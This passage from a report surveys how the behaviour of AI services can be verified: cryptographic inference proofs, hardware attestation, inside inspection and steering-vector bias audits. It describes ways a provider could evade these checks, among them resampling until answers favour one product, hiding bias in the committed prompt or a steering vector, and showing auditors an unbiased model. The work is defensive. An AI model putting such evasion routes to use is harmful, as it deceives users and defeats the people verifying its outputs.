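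*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a published code, called model_id, that commits the provider to the weights, number formats, sequence of calculations, hidden prompts, rules for restricting tokens, and sampling rule with its secret key. The provider also commits to a record of the whole calculation, and a proof tests randomly chosen parts of it. The customer can check this proof on an ordinary computer.

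Proving every step would be too slow, so the guarantee covers only errors that reach a set threshold. By default, it rules out answers in which at least half of the computation, measured by the work required, is wrong or at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule. The proof makes 105 random checks in each of three pools: computation on the input, computation on the output, and token choices. If half of a pool were wrong, the probability that all 105 checks missed the errors would be $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting such an answer accepted. Stricter thresholds require more computation, as the table shows.

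| Share of errors the guarantee rules out | Random checks | Proving cost | Altered tokens it still allows in a 300-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1× | 149 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95× | 89 |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1× | 59 |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6× | 29 |

Song chose the default with cost-cutting in mind, since a provider that substitutes a cheaper model gets most of the calculation wrong. A biased recommendation needs only one altered token, and the tokens after it are still chosen by the rules because the model continues from the existing text. Song states that the design is not guaranteed to catch small amounts of tampering with token selection.

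Random checks can still catch smaller deviations by chance, because a single failed check invalidates the proof. In a second version of the protocol, the customer supplies the randomness after the provider has committed to its record, so the provider can't retry until the checks miss the deviation. This version makes 51 checks on token choices and 102 on computation. For a 300-token answer with one altered token, the 51 checks would find the change an estimated 16% of the time. Steering would be much easier to find. Song's smallest test model has 28 layers, each with an attention step and an MLP step. If a vector corrupted one of these 56 steps on every token, and all the steps required the same amount of computation, the 102 checks would detect it an estimated 84% of the time. The full design should do better, because it also counts steps that depend on a faulty one as faulty. Song tested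 13 attacks, including rounded weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt, and the verifier rejected all of them, but none used a steering vector or a logit bias.

A provider could also favour A without breaking any rule. It chooses part of the random input for each answer, so it could write an answer, see that it recommends B, and start again with a new random value. If it did this once for half of the answers that didn't name A, A's share would rise from 45% to 57.4%, B's would fall to 34.9%, and the others would fall to 7.8%. This is almost exactly the effect of the +0.5 bias, and every answer sent would have a valid proof. The provider would have to write up to 28% more text. Song lists this kind of retrying as something the design doesn't prevent. The provider has to reveal its random value when the answer starts to appear, so the customer might notice the delay caused by retrying.

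An even simpler way is to put the favouritism in the committed configuration. If the hidden prompt contains an instruction to prefer A, or the sequence of calculations includes a steering vector, the proof will still be valid because the declared configuration ran. The customer can't inspect the configuration, since the design deliberately hides the prompts and the number of layers.

The commitment makes it harder to single out one customer. If everyone checks proofs against the same published model_id, the company can't quietly switch to another configuration for one person. It would have to build the exception into the shared configuration or publish a separate model_id, which the customer could notice by comparing it with the one others use. But the design doesn't verify what outside tools return, so a company could still bias one customer's answers through search results.

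The main obstacle to using these proofs is the computing time they require. In the first version, a proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 3,878 seconds for an answer that took 3.84 seconds to generate, about 1,000 times as long. The second version, on a more powerful graphics card, took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as the answer, and an ordinary processor checked the proof in 11 seconds. The largest model with a proof of a complete answer had 4 billion parameters, and that proof made only six checks. Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers and choosing them after the provider has committed to its answers.

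### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, handled a much larger model, Llama 2 70B, by proving only part of its computation. They split the computation into 163 chunks, committed to the numbers passed between them, and then proved the first chunk, the last chunk and three others chosen at random. Generating the proof took 1,259 seconds, and the verifier checked it in 46 seconds without the weights.

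This design detects a logit bias more reliably than steering. The proof always covers the last chunk, which includes the choice of the top-scoring token, so it would catch any bias that changed that choice. But the system handles only models that always choose the top-scoring token. A steering vector added at one layer makes only one chunk wrong, because the layers above it correctly process the altered activations. Three random checks among 161 chunks would find the faulty one 1.9% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance would take 160 independent audits of steered answers. The random choice of chunks also has to come from outside the provider, after the provider has committed. When the provider could generate it, each new attempt to avoid detection took 12.5 milliseconds in a test on the much smaller GPT-2.

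The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In a test on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this version picked the same top token as the ordinary one at about 85% of positions. A valid proof is therefore weak evidence about what a normal service ran. Lim and Yong note that a separate registry would have to record the rest of the configuration, including the decoding policy and the software version.

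In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to all the activations, and the verifier follows a random path back from one of the model's outputs to its input. At each layer, the verifier picks one activation and checks that it follows from the advertised weights and the activations that feed into it. The researchers tested this on an image classifier and on Llama 2 7B.

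Each path crosses every layer, so it would pass through the one where a company had added a steering vector. If the vector changed most of the activations there by more than rounding would, nearly every path should reveal it. The formal guarantee covers only a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the advertised one, so it may not cover steering that changes 12 recommendations in 100. Several attacks failed to evade the checks, including one based on swapping logits, but the protocol does not cover a bias that the sampler adds after the model has produced its logits. The method also reveals some of the model's internal numbers, which a company with secret weights might not accept.

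### Attested hardware

Attestation checks the software instead of the calculation, so it takes much less computing power. As a machine starts, a protected part of its hardware calculates a hash of each program the machine loads and signs the list of hashes with a built-in key. A customer's device can compare the hashes with a published list before it sends anything. Song cites measurements on an Nvidia H100 in which protected processing reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one.

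Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for AI requests too large for a phone, is a deployed example. According to Apple's description, a device encrypts its request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it. Apple publishes this software for outside researchers to examine and records its hashes in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. The servers have no remote login through which staff could change a running machine.

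Most of these features protect privacy, but some would also protect against hidden controls. A company can't easily alter one customer's answers if it can't tell whose request a server is handling. A constant bias would have to be in the software or its settings, where researchers could find it if the log covered both. The same applies to a vector for one topic and the classifier that switches it on.

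A hash of a program does not cover settings that the program reads later from a file or receives with a request. The steering plug-in for vLLM and OpenAI's logit bias both take their settings in one of these ways. If a company attested a server running software like this, but a separate, unattested machine passed requests to it, that machine could add a logit bias of +0.5 to one customer's requests and the attestation would remain valid. To prevent this, the signed list has to include the settings, the program has to refuse any others, and the customer's request has to reach the program unchanged.

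Attestation also shifts trust to the chip's maker. Song notes that it relies on the maker's keys and low-level software, and that secrets may leak through physical effects such as timing. Users of Private Cloud Compute rely on Apple for the design of both the chips and the service, although outsiders can check the published software.

### Reading the configuration from inside

An inspector with inside access can examine what the other methods take as given. The contents of Song's commitment are a useful checklist, since a loyalty could be in the weights, the sequence of calculations, the hidden prompts, the sampling rule or the token restrictions. The inspector would look for code that changes the activations between layers or the logits before sampling, small files of numbers that such code loads, and classifiers that switch that code on.

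The three cases would leave different traces. A constant bias appears as a token's ID next to the value 0.5. Steering on one topic needs a vector, a strength and a condition, which could be spread over several files. An intervention for one customer might leave no trace in the code, because the code could look up each account in a table of settings. An inspector who reads only the code would see an ordinary customisation feature, so inspectors also need access to the data.

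If the company logs which interventions acted on each request, an inspector can measure their effects instead of guessing them from the code. The inspector reruns a sample of real requests with each intervention switched off and compares the answers. These logs would also have shown which organisations Anthropic's hidden safeguards affected.

The company writes the logs and chooses which machines to show. Anchuri and colleagues describe a practice called fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model for its customers and an unbiased one during an audit. Customers can help expose this by giving inspectors their saved conversations, which should match the company's records and be reproducible from its declared configuration.

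To judge whether an intervention is improper, an inspector needs to know why it is there and what the company has promised, for example in a system spec of the kind Forethought proposes. An engineer might add the same 0.5 to the logits for a product's name because the model kept misspelling it or because the product's maker paid for the change. The inspector also has to test what a steering vector does, because its label may be wrong.

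### Steering vectors as an audit tool

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) uses steering to find bias. Its running example is a bank that uses a language model to rate loan applicants as good or bad risks. A standard test changes the words that reveal an applicant's gender and checks whether the rating changes. This can miss bias, because a model may infer gender from other details in the application.

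The auditors first decide how the model should behave, in this case that gender should not affect the rating. They remove or neutralise all explicit mentions of gender in the test applications. From separate texts, they then build a vector for gender and use it to alter the model's activations:

$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat v) + \lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction of the gender vector $v$, and $\rho$ measures how far the activation $h$ points in that direction. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ moves the activation to a neutral point. The auditors then vary $\lambda$ from −1 to 1, which pushes the model from one gender towards the other, and record the ratings. If the ratings change by more than a negligible amount on average, the model fails the audit.

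They applied this method to simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnoses, and consistently found that the models' predictions depended substantially on protected attributes such as gender, even where standard tests suggested little or no bias.

This result calls for caution because Mishra and colleagues proved that steering puts a model into states that almost no prompt could produce, so an audit might find a bias that never affects a real applicant. Cyberey and colleagues checked their results by changing the text of the applications in a different way, which also revealed bias that the standard test had missed, and reported that their vectors had little effect on other information relevant to the decisions. These checks make the finding more credible, but an auditor would have to repeat them for each new subject.

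Nobody has used the method to look for a hidden loyalty, but it could be adapted to do so. An auditor could describe two unnamed accounting programs with the same features, then push the model's activations towards the concept of company A while it processes the description of one of them. If the model is impartial, its recommendation should not change. The auditor would have to guess which company benefits, but could automate the test for hundreds of companies.

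The method measures how the model responds to a concept, so it would also pick up bias from the model's training. To tell whether the serving stack is responsible, the auditor would run the same test on the reference model and on the company's full system. The auditor would have to ask about a specific topic to detect steering limited to that topic, and use a specific customer's settings to detect an intervention aimed at that customer. The test would miss a constant logit bias if the auditor compared only descriptions without names, because the bias acts on the name itself.

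### Connecting an inspection to each answer

An inspection covers the system the company shows on the day. Proofs and attestation cover the answers customers receive, but they don't establish whether the configuration is acceptable. To combine inspection with proofs, the company could reveal the contents of its commitment to an inspector under a duty of confidentiality. The inspector would read and test them, then publicly approve that model_id. A customer who later received a valid proof for the same model_id would know, within the limits of the proof, that the approved configuration had produced the answer. With attestation, the inspector would approve a list of hashes instead.

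The arrangement would be hard to maintain because companies change their services often. In Song's design, any change to a hidden prompt produces a new model_id, so outsiders can see that something has changed but not what. An inspector would have to examine every new version, even if the company rewrote its prompts weekly, or customers would have to accept answers from a configuration that no outsider had read.
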